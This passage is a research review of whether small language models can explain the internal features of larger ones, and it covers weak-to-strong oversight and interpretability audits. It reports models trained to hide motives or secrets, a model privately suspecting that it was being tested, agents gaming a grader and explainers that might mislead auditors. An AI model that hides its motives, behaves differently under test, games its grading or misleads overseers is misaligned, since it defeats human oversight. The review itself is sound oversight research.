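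Other measures of SAE quality have problems too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited the measures in SAEBench and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them and that the others are noisier than the field assumes.

### Descriptions that are too broad

A description has good recall if it covers the texts on which the feature fires, and good precision if the feature fires on the texts it covers. Gao and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 2023 score depends far more on recall. In their example, a description covering every "stop" scored highly for a "don't stop" neuron. They expect such failures to worsen as dictionaries grow and features become more specific.

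This mistake can have little effect on the score in a standard test. Suppose, for illustration, that the feature fires in 5 of every 10,000 passages and the word "stop" appears in 50, including those 5. The broad description then has a precision of only 10%. Now take a detection test with 100 passages that activate the feature and 100 random ones that don't. On average, fewer than one of the random passages would contain "stop", so a perfect scorer using the broad description would be right about 99.8% of the time.

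*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* makes a similar argument about the original simulation test, which used five strongly activating passages and five random ones. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its description is "year 2000 and 2001". The test can reveal the error only if "2001" appears in a random passage. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

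The study then tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions by GPT-4 had scored at least 0.8. To measure precision, the team had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fit each description and put them into sentences, then checked whether the neuron fired. To measure recall, they collected text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the text fit the description. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50, even though these were the best-scoring descriptions. One neuron, described as responding to days of the week, did not fire on a sentence about Thursday but did fire on one about Philadelphia.

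Among these neurons, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. All the neurons scored in the narrow range above 0.8, and within that range the score evidently doesn't identify which descriptions are accurate. It could still be useful across a wider range.

Some descriptions are too ambiguous to test properly. More than 30% of GPT-4's neuron descriptions contain the phrase "related to". For "mentions of pizza and related food items", a scorer has to decide whether pasta counts, and two scorers may decide differently.

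Precision is easier to measure when the description is a formal rule. Gao and colleagues used an improved version of Neuron to Graph, a program that describes features without using a language model as the explainer. It cuts each activating passage down to the shortest ending that still activates the feature, then tests which tokens it can replace without losing the activation. This produces token patterns with wildcards, which a computer can check against any amount of text. One feature's patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so they were nearly always right when they matched but missed almost half the cases. Another feature's patterns had a precision of 0.06. Such rules cannot express most concepts, but they could be used to check an explainer's description of a simple feature with little computation.

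The obvious remedy for descriptions in English is to test them on near misses. Paulo and colleagues suggest taking passages from features whose directions are similar to that of the feature under test. They cite earlier work, including EleutherAI's, in which a significant fraction of descriptions could not distinguish a feature from its close neighbours. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) instead look for sentences that closely resemble those that activate the feature but do not activate it themselves. They report that these sentences falsify descriptions more effectively and reveal biases in existing methods.

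Comparing several scores can also reveal that a description is vague. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a Gemma 2 9B feature labelled as verbs that link a subject to additional information, often in a formal tone. The label identified the right kind of word but not the right kind of passage, so it scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. Another label, for web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, because it didn't specify which part of the address activated the feature and the simulator had to predict this.

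It isn't clear that small explainers are especially prone to broad descriptions. The clarity score in *FADE* penalises such descriptions, and the 8B explainer scored 82% as high as GPT-4o on it. On easier tests, the 8B explainer achieves about the same share of the 70B model's gain. But the model being explained in *FADE* had only 2 billion parameters, and the gap between explainers might be wider for a larger model with narrower features.

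### One label for many features

Even an accurate description may not distinguish one feature from another. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M that experts had labelled by hand. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 features across 18 layers.

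McCann measures how much a label narrows down the choice of feature:

I = log₂ N − Σ (nₐ / N) log₂ nₐ

Here N is the number of features, nₐ is the number that share label a, and the sum runs over the labels. With four features, two labelled "plural nouns" and two with unique labels, I is 2 − (2/4) × 1, or 1.5 bits out of a possible 2. For the 722 features, I is 6.65 bits out of 9.50. The 2.85-bit gap means that someone who knows the label is still, in effect, choosing among about seven features.

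These figures probably overstate the problem for a random sample of features, because this collection covers a narrow range of concepts in unusual depth. Many of its labels concern singular and plural nouns and verbs. A shared label is also not always a mistake, since a model may represent the same concept in several layers. But the experts' notes show that short labels lose information. For example, some of the "plural nouns" features fire mainly in algebra or scientific writing, which the label omits.

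McCann expects machine-written labels to repeat at least as often but did not measure them. Small explainers might repeat labels even more often if they rely on common phrases. Counting repeated labels from explainers of different sizes would be an easy way to check.

McCann also proposes a discrimination score. For feature f and a similar feature g, the scorer receives f's description and two passages, one that activates only f and one that activates only g. The score is the share of pairs in which the scorer rates the first passage as more likely to activate f, averaged over several similar features. A description that fits both features equally well gets about 0.5. With eight similar features and four pairs for each, the scorer judges 64 passages, fewer than the 200 per feature that Paulo and colleagues used for detection. McCann has not yet tested the score on real descriptions.

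### What a feature does to the output

All the tests so far concern the text that activates a feature, but that text may not reveal what the feature does. Bills and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It could make the model capitalize the next word or help it count sentences. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that fires on text about business competition and promotes words about war. It seems to help the model produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which would be hard to infer from the activating text or the promoted words alone.

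*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested whether GPT-4's descriptions identify neurons that affect GPT-2 XL's behaviour. If some neurons carry the year in the prompt "The year after 2023 is", replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. The team ranked each layer's neurons by how well their descriptions matched a concept such as numbers or locations, then replaced the activations of the top-ranked ones. On most tasks, this worked no better than choosing neurons at random.

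Choosing neurons whose activations closely tracked the relevant words worked much better than choosing them by their descriptions. Influential neurons therefore existed, but the descriptions did not identify them. A larger explainer would probably not have helped, since GPT-4 is already far larger than GPT-2 XL, the model it described.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues instead generated descriptions from a feature's effects, using GPT-4o mini as the explainer for subjects from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. One method multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the subject's final activations into token scores, then gives the explainer the tokens the feature most promotes and suppresses. Another amplifies the feature on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change most. To test a description, they amplified the feature while the subject generated text, and a judge chose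 which of three sets of text matched the description.

Descriptions based on activating text better predicted what activates a feature, while descriptions based on effects better predicted what the feature does, often by up to 15% to 30%. Transluce's descriptions, which a simulator had selected from many samples, showed the same pattern. An explainer given both kinds of evidence usually did better on both tests. Training a small explainer only to raise its simulation score could therefore leave it no better at describing effects.

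The team also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 Gemma features where both had passed their tests. The descriptions were similar for 41 features. The description of the effect was more general for 23, the two complemented each other for another 23, and they had no clear connection for 13.

Effects can also help with features that never fire on the test corpus, which make up to 29% of some Gemma 2 SAEs. A text-based explainer of any size has no examples to work from for these features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the descriptions of effects, and the promoted and suppressed tokens, to write prompts that might activate the silent features. This worked for 62% of those in the residual stream, but only 9% of those in MLP layers.

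### Whether effects are easier for a small model to describe

Paulo and colleagues make the best argument that a small explainer could keep up with a much larger subject: some effects may stay simple to describe however capable the subject becomes. They had Llama 3.1 8B describe the effects of Gemma 2 9B's features, a size ratio of 0.9. The scorer was also an 8B model, the base version of Llama, which they chose because its probabilities are better calibrated.

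Their intervention score measures how much more likely the scorer considers a description after reading text that the subject wrote with the feature amplified:

S = Eₓ[ E log p(z | i) − E log p(z | g) ]

Here z is the description, x is a prompt, i is the subject's continuation with the feature amplified, g is an ordinary continuation, and E denotes an average. The scorer estimates the probability of the description after each continuation and does not have to predict an activation. For example, if that probability is 0.001 after the ordinary continuation and 0.01 after the amplified one, the pair contributes ln 10, or about 2.3.

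A very strong intervention could make the subject repeat one word, which would be trivial to describe. The team therefore compared interventions of equal strength, defined as

σ = Eₓ[ D_KL(p(·|x) ‖ p_I(·|x)) ]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how much the subject's next-token probabilities with the intervention, p_I, differ from its normal ones, p. The team adjusted each feature's amplification until σ was within 10% of a chosen value.

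One feature in layer 32 had a detection score of only 0.6, but amplifying it made the subject model write words associated with reputation. Across features, intervention and fuzzing scores were slightly negatively correlated. Intervention scores were higher in later layers, probably because these are closer to the output.

An effect is easy to describe only if it appears in the output as a recognisable group of words. Liu and Deng (2026) tested for this in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, using model weights. A feature passed if the ten tokens it promoted most were similar in both spelling and meaning, and its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. Only 24.0% of Gemma 2 2B's features and 25.6% of Gemma 2 9B's passed. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from near zero in the earliest layers to over 50% in the last.

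The similar results for the two Gemma models are weak evidence that subject size makes no difference, because Liu and Deng set the thresholds separately for each model, using the median of one layer. The spelling requirement also excludes features with simple effects on differently spelled words, such as the names of colours. The true share of features with easily described effects could therefore be well above a quarter.

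However, many features have effects that no list of words would capture. Liu and Deng identified features that influence which earlier tokens the next layer attends to. Removing one changed the attention pattern at its position by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a comparable feature, depending on the model and layer. To describe what such a feature does, an explainer would have to work out why the subject attends to one token and not another, which could be as hard as describing what activates the feature.

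Safety-relevant effects may also take time to appear, and Paulo and colleagues gave their scorer at most eight new tokens. A feature that leads the subject to follow a deceptive plan might not promote any particular word. An 8B model can describe some effects of features in a 9B subject, but these results don't show that it could recognise a long-term strategy in a much larger one.

### Features beyond the explainer's knowledge

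An explainer that lacks the relevant knowledge is likely to give a broad answer that standard tests fail to penalise. Suppose a feature fires on proofs that use compactness, a property in advanced mathematics. A small explainer that does not recognise the argument might write "formal mathematical language". That description fits every passage that activates the feature and would fit few random passages, so it could score almost as well as the correct one.

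Passages of 32 tokens cannot show that a feature depends on a plan the subject made 2,000 tokens earlier, and a larger explainer would not recover the connection. Longer passages might not disadvantage small explainers much. In tests by Kurtić and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B nearly matched the 70B model on long inputs but fell far behind it on difficult requests. If these abilities carry over to explaining features, small explainers should have more trouble with expert knowledge than with length alone.

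*Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (2026), which appeared at ICML as *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, finds that features that seem to represent reasoning can instead track surface patterns that accompany it. The researchers could change reasoning texts that strongly activated a feature so that they no longer did, and amplifying such features barely changed benchmark results. For these features, a small explainer that wrote "the word 'therefore'" could be more accurate than a large one that wrote "logical deduction". The paper also argues that an SAE may keep the simple cue and discard the more complex pattern behind it, in which case no explainer could describe that pattern from the feature.

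The evidence that small models mislabel difficult features more often is indirect. Paulo and colleagues and *FADE* report results for whole samples, which may contain few features that require expert knowledge. If the 8B explainer struggled mainly with the hardest features, it should trail the 70B model most at the low end of the scores. The gap in fuzzing scores is 0.07 at the lower quartile and 0.05 at the upper one, but the gap in detection scores is 0.04 at both. This is not a clear pattern, and low-scoring features may be incoherent rather than difficult.

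### An experiment on difficult features

A direct test would give the same features to explainers of several sizes and check whether the gap between them widens on harder features. The subject could be Gemma 3 27B, which has publicly available SAEs. The explainers could be Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, which range from about 0.04 times the subject's size to equal size.

The experimenters would need to rate difficulty without using the explainers' scores, or the result would be circular. For long-range features, they could measure, as Neuron to Graph does, the shortest ending of a passage that still produces at least half the original activation. For specialist features, people with the relevant training could judge how much education someone would need to recognise what the passages have in common. Each explainer would receive passages long enough to contain the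 pattern.

One capable scorer should grade all the descriptions on both random passages and near misses, and a separate test should measure how well the descriptions predict each feature's effects. If small explainers do worse than larger ones on difficult features only when the test includes near misses, the usual scores have missed the small explainers' errors.

The sample could be fairly small. Let s be the standard deviation, across features, of the difference between two explainers' scores. Let D be the amount by which the gap on difficult features exceeds the gap on easy ones. For an 80% chance of detecting D at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

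n = 2 × (2.8 s / D)²

features. If s is 0.15 and D is 0.05, n is about 140. More passages per feature would reduce s, and with it the number of features required.

A companion test could use artificial features with known answers. Atkinson and Feucht describe a method in which researchers built functions that score text for a chosen theme, such as sarcasm, and then had a language model identify the theme. The model succeeded for 88% of the functions, and for about 67% when the researchers added a lot of noise or restricted the available text. Researchers could use the same method with themes from research mathematics or molecular biology to measure how often each explainer gives a plausible but wrong answer.

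## What this means for overseeing a stronger model

In weak-to-strong oversight, a less capable model supervises a more capable one. People may eventually have to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully judge, and researchers study this problem now by putting a small model in the human's place. In most of this research, the weak model supplies the labels used to train the strong one. Using a small model to explain a large one is a related problem, but only some of the lessons apply to it.

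### Weak teachers and strong students

The standard experiment comes from OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned a small model on correct labels for a task and had this "teacher" label new examples, mistakes included. They then fine-tuned a much larger "student" on the teacher's labels. To find the student's ceiling, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

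PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where each term is a score on the same test. If the teacher gets 60% right, the ceiling is 90% and the student gets 75%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student that did no better than its teacher would have a PGR of 0.

With GPT-4 as the student and a teacher at about the level of GPT-2, the performance gap recovered (PGR) on language tasks was typically about 0.5. It rose to nearly 0.8 when training also rewarded confidence in the student's own answers. A student can outperform its teacher because it already has much of the knowledge the task requires, so training on the teacher's labels only has to elicit it. The method worked much less well for judging chatbot responses, which is closer to what an overseer would have to do.

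Later work found that results depend on the size of the gap between teacher and student. In *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024), which used image classifiers, the PGR fell steadily as the teacher became weaker relative to the student. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports that a 7B model gained more from another 7B model as its teacher than from a 1.5B model. A theoretical analysis, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), concludes that the teacher needs to be well calibrated as well as accurate.

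The highest PGR so far came from AI agents in a 2026 experiment with a 0.5B teacher and a 4B student, a size ratio of about 0.13. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two human researchers reached a PGR of 0.23 in seven days, and Claude agents then raised it to 0.97 in five more days for about $18,000. But the agents also gamed the grading in ways Anthropic had not anticipated, and the gains vanished in production, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. A high PGR on one pair of models and one dataset is therefore weak evidence that a method will work elsewhere.

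### Where the comparison with explanations breaks down

Burns and colleagues point out that a weak teacher's mistakes are harder to deal with than random ones because they depend on the example. The teacher tends to fail on examples that are difficult for it, and a small explainer probably does too.

Today's experiments may also make both problems look easier than they will be. GPT-4's training text contained many examples of people doing the tasks in the OpenAI experiment, which may have made its abilities easier to bring out than those of a future superhuman model. Similarly, a small explainer and a large subject learn from much the same human writing, so the explainer has probably encountered most of the subject's concepts in training. It would lose that advantage if the subject developed its own concepts.

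The main difference is that a strong student can ignore some of its teacher's mistakes in training, whereas a feature description has no student to improve on it. If a small explainer writes "formal mathematical language" for a feature about compactness, the auditor reads that description uncorrected. An 8B explainer keeps four-fifths of the 70B explainer's gain, but this fraction is not a PGR, despite the similar calculation, because it measures the quality of the weak model's own work.

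Anyone who can run the larger model can test an explanation of its internals against its real activations, without knowing the right explanation in advance. A weak teacher's labels have no such check when nobody can judge the student's work. Testing an explanation still depends on the test text, though, and writing a near miss for a concept like compactness takes some knowledge of that concept.

Researchers might be able to combine the two approaches by having a small explainer label several thousand features of a large subject, then training a copy of the subject on those labels. The copy might then write better descriptions than the ones it learned from. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* offers a hint of this, as an 8B reader's descriptions had a slightly higher simulation score than Neuronpedia labels of the kind it had trained on. But nobody appears to have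 tried the experiment with labels from an explainer much smaller than the subject.

### How quickly a capability gap hurts

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how an overseer's chances change with the gap in ability. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or contain a "Houdini". In Debate, for example, the Guard judges an argument between two Houdinis, and in Mafia the Guards try to work out which player is secretly working against them. Each model received an Elo rating for each role, as in chess. The Guard's chance of winning is

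p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

where G and H are the ratings of the Guard and the Houdini in that game. Equal ratings give 50%, and a Guard rated 400 points lower wins 1 time in 11, or about 9%.

A gap in general ability does not always produce the same gap in a particular game. In Debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at winning, so oversight improved as models did. In another game, a Houdini hides flaws in computer programs and a Guard tries to find them. The Houdini's rating rose faster than the Guard's as models became more capable, but mainly because its programs worked more often, not because it hid the flaws better.

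Engels and colleagues also estimated how often nested oversight would succeed. In this setup, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. With a gap of 400 points in general ability, it would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia and about 10% in the other two games. The rates fall for stronger systems. Every step has to succeed, so a chain of three explainers that each worked 80% of the time would work 51% of the time.

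These percentages don't apply directly to describing features, which is not a contest of this kind. The curve that Engels and colleagues fit to each game is more useful here. An overseer's performance is very poor below some minimum ability, improves steadily with ability above that, and levels off beyond a certain point. Explainers seem to follow a similar curve, since the 3B model in *FADE* did far better than the 1B model and larger ones added fairly little.

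If that is right, an 8B explainer may do well on 2B and 9B subjects because most of their features are easy enough to put it near the top of the curve. A much larger subject could have harder features, which would move the curve to the right. The same explainer might then be on the steep part, where a larger explainer would do much better. The existing tests cannot rule this out because they all use fairly small subjects.

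### Arguments for and against a small explainer

The most practical argument for small explainers is coverage. An auditor who doesn't know where a problem lies needs some description of every feature, and rough descriptions of all 16 million may be more useful than excellent descriptions of 16,000. Small explainers can also run locally, which keeps data about an unreleased model private.

A small explainer is also easier to examine. An auditor can keep one fixed version for years, run it on thousands of features with known answers and learn which kinds of feature it gets wrong. Transluce has already described every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, which could plausibly serve as an explainer, but those descriptions are not good enough to certify that the model is reliable. A strong explainer could in principle deliberately give misleading explanations, and a weaker one is less likely to be able to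 do so undetected.

However, a small explainer that is easy to examine can still be wrong. It is likely to miss some expert concepts, such as a dangerous technique in molecular biology, and these could be the ones that matter most in a highly capable subject model.

Small explainers can also be wrong without giving any sign of it. The readers in *Activation Oracles* frequently guess because they were never trained to express uncertainty. Larger readers have the same fault, but a small explainer probably has more to be uncertain about, so an auditor who relies on one has a greater need for it to indicate when its answers are uncertain.

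A further objection is that the published comparisons only test explainers at least half the size of the model they explain. An 8B explainer overseeing a frontier model might be one hundredth of its size or less.

### Whether falling prices remove the need

If capable models soon cost almost nothing to run, saving money is a poor reason to use a weak one. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. For example, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, a newer model did as well for a small fraction of a cent.

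Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower decline. Adjusted for quality, prices fell by 0.73 log points a year over 2025 and 2026, or roughly half each year. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens as each token became cheaper. The index is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into training data changed it by 0.49 log points a year.

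The two estimates imply very different future costs for explainer agents, the expensive case. At the lowest price that Parkhamchuk and Payne paid, using an agent to describe a million features costs $390,000. After one year, this would fall to $30,000 at Roodman's 13-fold rate, or to $188,000 at Zhu's quality-adjusted rate. Agents would take about three years at the faster rate, and more than ten at the slower one, to reach the $200 that one-shot descriptions from a 70B model cost now. Roodman's measure may be closer to an auditor's situation, because it follows the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, and an auditor can switch to whichever model that is.

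Both estimates are for a fixed level of ability, though newer subjects are more capable. Falling prices make it cheaper to explain an existing model, and an auditor could redescribe its features every year with a better explainer. But an explainer as capable as the newest subject will always be a frontier model at a frontier price, and a small explainer will remain cheaper than that however prices change.

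Using a smaller model for one-shot descriptions saves too little to justify much loss of quality, but the saving is much larger for methods that describe individual activations. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generate about 500 tokens for each activation, which makes them impractical to run on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. The main stage of training one for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours. A much smaller model could allow monitoring of far more text, if it could describe the activations at all.

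### Audits that used a model's internals

An overseer wants descriptions of internals mainly to find things that a model's behaviour does not reveal. To test whether these descriptions help, researchers train a model to have a secret or an odd habit and see whether an auditor can discover it.

*Activation Oracles* includes two such tests with published success rates. In the first, a secret-word test like that of Torrielli and colleagues, a 9B reader of Gemma-2-9B identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method based on internals. In the second, Llama-3.3-70B followed a coded instruction without revealing it. A 70B reader identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method.

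Looking inside the model wasn't always necessary. Across these two tests and a third about the user's gender, the readers matched or beat the best method that used only the model's text on only two. That method simply had the model continue a sentence in which the user begins to reveal the secret. Bauer and colleagues similarly note that an auditor can often learn the same thing from the subject's written reasoning as from their improved readers.

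Fraser-Taliente and colleagues set a harder task. Their subject was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to do whatever it believed the automated grader used in its training would rate highly, and to hide this motive. This training gave it dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. The auditor, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model from a larger size class, had to find the motive behind the habits. Anthropic reports that it succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with a natural language autoencoder, and in less than 3% without one, even with other interpretability tools. It could not search the subject's training data in either case.

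That is a clear improvement, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. Five independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would give a 50% chance that at least one was right, but the auditor would still have to work out which one. The autoencoder also did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agent found. When the agent could search the text from the first stage of training, searching alone worked well and the autoencoder added nothing.

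Two details of the set-up may have helped the autoencoder. It started as a copy of the subject, which had been trained on invented documents about the grader's biases, so some of that knowledge was already in its weights. The team also changed the grading rules because earlier versions gave too little credit for evidence from the model's internals. The change seems reasonable, but it favours the tool that supplies such evidence. Two authors did check the grader against their own judgement of 22 reports.

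SAE features did not reliably help in this audit. They revealed individual habits, including a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the motive that connected them. The SAE had trained only on general text, which may have contained the concept too rarely for the SAE to learn a feature for it.

Natural language autoencoders have also found traits that nobody planted. Anthropic reports that the descriptions suggested Claude suspected a test 16% of the time when it was being tested for destructive actions while coding, although this suspicion never appeared in its output. The figure was 26% on a standard set of programming problems and below 1% on real conversations. Nobody can directly check what the model believed, but the measure fell or stayed the same when the team made the tests more realistic, as expected if it tracks suspicion.

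The size of these successes depends on how the researchers made the test models. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 models of about 1 billion parameters to each have one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They also made 96 distilled models, which learned a quirk only by imitating the output of another model that had it.

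Activation readers identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained directly, but only 16.3% of the time in distilled models. The rate was 5.6% for distilled models whose teacher had learned its quirk through direct preference optimisation. It was 10.8% when the team worked the quirk into the model's original training instead of adding it afterwards. Real models probably acquire unwanted traits in ways closer to these than to the usual short burst of extra training, so the success rates of other audits may overstate how well activation readers would work on real models.

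| Audit | Subject | Reader | Success with the reader | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret word (*Activation Oracles*) | Gemma-2-9B | Same size | 21% | 4% with the best earlier method based on internals |
| Coded instruction (*Activation Oracles*) | Llama-3.3-70B | Same size | 59% | 52% with the best earlier method based on internals |
| Hidden motive (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) | Claude Haiku 3.5 | Same size, used by a Sonnet 4.6 agent | 12–15% | Under 3% without the reader |
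| Harmless quirks (Szablewski and colleagues) | OLMo2 1B and Gemma 3 1B | Activation oracle | 41% if trained directly, 16% if distilled | Near zero for most models from ordinary output |

Szablewski and colleagues also had access to each model from before it acquired the quirk, and their methods usually worked best on the difference between the two versions' activations. An auditor of a frontier model may have no earlier version known to be free of the problem.

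None of these audits tested a reader much smaller than its subject, and in the hidden-motive audit the agent using the reader was probably larger than the subject. The audits show that internals can help a capable auditor, but not how much they would help a weak one.

### A two-stage review

An auditor could use a small explainer to decide which features to examine more closely and leave the final judgement to a strong one. Suppose the subject model has a million features, of which 100 matter for safety. The small explainer describes all million, and flags 70% of those that matter and 1% of the rest.

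| | Features that matter | Other features | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to the strong explainer | 70 | 9,999 | 10,069 |
| Never looked at again | 30 | 989,901 | 989,931 |

The strong explainer now has about 10,070 features to examine, or 1% of the total. At $0.39 to $1.70 each, an agent could examine them for about $4,000 to $17,000, instead of $390,000 to $1.7 million for the full set. But fewer than 1 in 140 of the flagged features matter, so the strong explainer has to be accurate. If it recognises 90% of the 70 that matter and wrongly confirms 1% of the other 9,999, people will receive 63 real cases and about 100 false alarms.

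The 30 missed features are a more serious problem, because a better strong explainer does not recover them. They are also hard to detect. If the auditor checks 10,000 of the unflagged features at random, the chance of finding at least one of the 30 is only about 26%. Raising that chance to 95% would take a sample of about 94,000, more than nine times the number of features the small explainer flagged.

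The analysis so far doesn't cover which features the small explainer misses. Suppose 70 of the 100 features are easy to recognise and 30 require expert knowledge. The table compares an explainer that misses features at random with one that misses all the hard ones.

| | Random misses | Hardest features missed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy features sent on, out of 70 | 49 | 70 |
| Hard features sent on, out of 30 | 21 | 0 |
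| Total sent on | 70 | 70 |

Both explainers catch 70% of the features that matter, so an overall accuracy test would not distinguish them. But in the second case, the strong explainer never receives the features that require its greater knowledge. The review would look successful because it had many confirmed findings, but it would miss everything that a small model cannot understand.

Adding another small explainer helps only if the two make different mistakes. If each independently misses 30% of features, together they miss 9 of every 100 instead of 30. If both miss the same hard features, they still miss 30, and the strong explainer may have almost twice as many harmless features to examine. Explainers from different developers might make more varied mistakes than two from the same family, but both will do poorly on subjects that are rare in the training text they share.

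A better remedy is to send on features that the small explainer describes badly, as well as those it labels as dangerous. Warning signs include a description that fails on near misses, repeated attempts that give conflicting descriptions, and a strong effect on the output that the description doesn't explain. Suppose these signs pick out another 50,000 features, including 20 of the 30 that the small explainer missed. Sending them on would cost an extra $20,000 to $85,000 at the agent prices above and leave only 10 missed. The small explainer wouldn't have to understand a hard feature, as long as a test could detect its failure.

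The tests need to include near misses, because a vague description such as "formal mathematical language" would pass if they used only random passages. Before relying on a two-stage review, an auditor could add features with known meanings at several levels of difficulty and count how many at each level reach the strong explainer.

### Letting the strong model explain itself

The alternative is to train a copy of the subject to describe its own internals. A copy has the subject's knowledge, so it is less likely to lack a concept that the subject uses. Because it shares the subject's weights, it can also read the subject's activations better than most other models can. But the auditor then depends on the model being audited.

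Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that this dependence may be less of a problem than it seems. Their reader receives a single activation, not the whole conversation, so it has less to reason from than the subject does. Its training rewards it for including whatever helps reconstruct that activation. It might therefore report honestly even when the subject would not. The argument is plausible, but the team presents it as a possibility and warns that a model may contain information it cannot put into words.

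Good reconstruction is also only weak evidence that a reader's descriptions are true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes autoencoders for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 that were first trained on deliberately implausible statements. They reconstructed activations nearly as well as the ordinary version, yet 99.3% of their statements were implausible. A reader's descriptions depend heavily on the examples it starts from, and overseers couldn't tell from a low reconstruction error that those examples were bad.

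One compromise is to build the reader from an earlier version of the subject. The readers in *Activation Oracles* were trained on the original models and then read fine-tuned copies without further training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build readers from early stages of a Claude model's training. These readers seem to transfer between versions, although the team did not study this carefully. Such a reader keeps most of the benefit of shared weights without sharing what the subject learned later, but it offers no protection against a trait that the earlier version already had.

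In the hidden-motive audit, the reader began as a copy of the model with the motive. Researchers could repeat the audit with a reader built from the ordinary Claude Haiku 3.5, which was not trained on the invented documents, to test how much is lost when the reader isn't a copy. If the success rate stayed near 12% to 15%, auditors could avoid building readers from the suspect model's weights. If it fell to 3%, the original reader's success would have depended on sharing what the subject had learned from those documents, and a small reader from another model family would probably do no better than 3%.

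A small model could also check a strong one's explanations instead of writing its own. A copy of the subject model would describe each feature, and a small scorer would compare the description with the subject's real activations, which don't depend on what the copy wrote. An 8B scorer is already good enough to rank explainers in the right order. It would be least reliable on descriptions that use ideas it doesn't understand, so experts would still have to check a sample of those.
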